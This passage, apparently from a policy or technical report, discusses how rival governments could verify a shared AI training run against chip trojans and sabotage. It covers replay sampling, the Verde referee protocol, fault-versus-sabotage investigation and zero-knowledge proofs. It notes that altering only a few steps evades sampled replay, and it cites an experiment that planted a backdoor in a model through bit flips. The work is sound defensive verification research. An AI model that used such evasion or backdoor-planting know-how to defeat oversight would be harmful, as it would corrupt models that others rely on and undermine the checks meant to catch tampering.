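Finding three independent suppliers is difficult. SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on chips that might contain trojans, relied on physically different processors. According to Cankaya, however, its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. In the example run, the United States could bring Nvidia accelerators and China could bring Ascends. The host would struggle to find a third independent supplier, because AMD's and Google's AI chips are American too. It might have to use slower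 chips, perhaps from South Korea or Japan.

Even Nvidia and Huawei are not fully independent, since TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in Huawei's 910C. Sharing a factory is less dangerous than sharing a design, because a saboteur at the factory would have to make two quite different circuits produce the same wrong number from the same data to fool the comparison. Each side would also have to write its own arithmetic library, because a flaw in a shared one could affect all three machines.

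If China had no suitable accelerators, it could run an emulator like Cankaya's on its own server processors, once someone had extended it to training, but this would be very slow. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* puts the peak speed of a current AMD server processor at about 27 trillion operations per second. It assumes 60% use and at least a tenfold slowdown from emulation, which leaves at most about 1.6 trillion. If an accelerator did 900 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for a B200, rechecking its work in real time would take more than 500 such processors. China could recheck a few minutes of work from a few accelerators, but not whole hours of the cluster's work.

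### How much of the run to repeat

Suppose the two sides replay 300 of the 1,440 hours. This would take 6 million accelerator-hours, or about 21% of the original computation. By the sampling formula used for chip inspection, the replay would have about a 96% chance of catching tampering that affected 14 of the hours, but only a 21% chance if it affected a single hour.

To keep pace with the run, China would need about 4,200 accelerators as fast as the American ones, or 8,300 at half the speed. Huawei could supply that many. These accelerators would hold the whole model, so the United States would want them sealed as tightly as the main cluster, preferably in the same building. The machines would also need enough memory for a 10-terabyte checkpoint, and software that gave the same results when fewer accelerators shared the work. Rhyner and colleagues showed this on a small scale by changing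 how they divided the training among AMD accelerators.

Checking single steps instead of whole hours can take much less computation. If the run has 100,000 steps, each takes about 52 seconds. One rack of 72 accelerators as fast as those in the run could replay a step in four hours, or 360 steps in 60 days. If a saboteur altered every step in 14 of the run's hours, those 360 checks would catch it about 97% of the time, using less than 0.4% of the computation the run itself used.

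The saving disappears if the saboteur alters only one step in each of those 14 hours, because the rack would then have about a 5% chance of catching any of them. An attack on only a few steps is a realistic worry, since several rounds of bit flips were enough to plant a backdoor in a model in the *DeepVenom* experiment. Replaying 21% of all steps would catch at least one of five altered steps about 69% of the time.

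Checking a step also requires the state it started from. Saving every starting state would take an exabyte of storage, but the cluster could keep the previous state in memory until the draw and save it only if the parties chose that step. Spread over 20,000 accelerators, the extra state would take up half a gigabyte on each. Donaghy and colleagues found that hashing every step added about six seconds per step, but they expect to remove nearly all of this delay by hashing on the accelerators.

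Only a full replay would reliably catch a single altered step. It would take another 28.8 million accelerator-hours, or 288 days on a cluster of 4,200 accelerators. China would then have a copy of the model produced by its own chips and would no longer need to trust the American ones. But if China could do this quickly, it would also have enough computing power to train the model by itself, so it would have less reason to join unless it wanted the Americans' data and methods or a way to watch what they were doing.

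### Finding the first wrong number

When two results differ, the parties can find the source without repeating everything. Arun and colleagues designed *Verde* for a customer who hires several untrusted companies to train the same model. A referee with little computing power settles any dispute:

1. Each company sends the hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
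2. The companies rerun that interval and save checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they have isolated one training step.
3. They hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree.
4. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee does that one operation and sees who was wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one company is honest.

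In the joint run, the parties could narrow the dispute further, to a single entry in a matrix. That entry might be the sum of 16,000 products, which even the 1970s processor proposed for warhead inspections could calculate in a few minutes. The two governments could therefore use a chip that both had examined completely to settle a dispute over 20,000 accelerators. This also protects the United States against a false accusation, since China would have to show where the mismatch was.

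### Fault or sabotage

The parties can know which machine was wrong without knowing why. Cankaya treats a missing record, or one that does not match its hash, as an outright failure by the party that had to supply it. By contrast, a failed recomputation only starts an investigation, and the proposal leaves open how that investigation should work.

The parties should expect some innocent mismatches. At the rate of silent data corruption reported for large runs, the 300 replayed hours would include about one or two faults large enough for engineers to notice. Exact replay would probably find more, because it also detects smaller errors.

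Repeating the disputed operation on different chips would help investigators find the cause. If the error never returns, it was probably a passing fault, although a trojan set to activate on a particular date would look the same. An error that returns on only one accelerator points to a defective or altered chip, which inspectors could compare with its neighbours under a microscope. If every accelerator of that type makes the same error, wear is no longer a plausible explanation, and investigators should turn to the design, the firmware or the compiler. The error could still be a design mistake, but it would look more suspicious if it appeared only after training on a particular document, or if correcting it changed how the model answered certain questions.

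A joint run has an advantage over inspecting a rival's data centre because the two sides can repair the model without agreeing on who was to blame. They return to the last checkpoint before the error and continue from there. This removes a saboteur's alteration even if everyone accepts the excuse that a chip was worn out. But the replay has to be prompt, because if China took 30 days to report an error, the parties would have to discard 30 days of training or keep a model they knew was altered.

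As with the paired guarantee processors, the parties should limit how often either side can stop the run this way, since either could fake errors on its own checking machines.

### Proofs instead of replay

China could use the zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier to check the cluster's work without any accelerators of its own. Both sides already know the code and data, so they would need the proofs only to show that the calculation was correct, not to keep anything secret.

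Producing a proof still takes far too much computation. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. At that rate, the whole example cluster would need 417 days to prove one hour of training. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. With their own method, they trained and audited a comparable step in about six seconds.

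Proofs are closer to practical use for inference, where a checker can sample many small, separate requests. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Karvonen and colleagues count another 986 seconds for preparing the commitments. Cankaya calculates from the proving time alone that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, a monitor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests on a 200,000-GPU fleet broke the rules.

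These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be faster. Cankaya cites a survey predicting that specialised hardware will speed up proving by a factor of 10 to 100. The cluster would then need between four and 42 days to prove one hour of the example run. Such proofs also work with integers, and nobody has yet shown how to efficiently reproduce an accelerator's floating-point rounding inside one. The exact arithmetic developed for replay might help, since it leaves much less rounding to reproduce.
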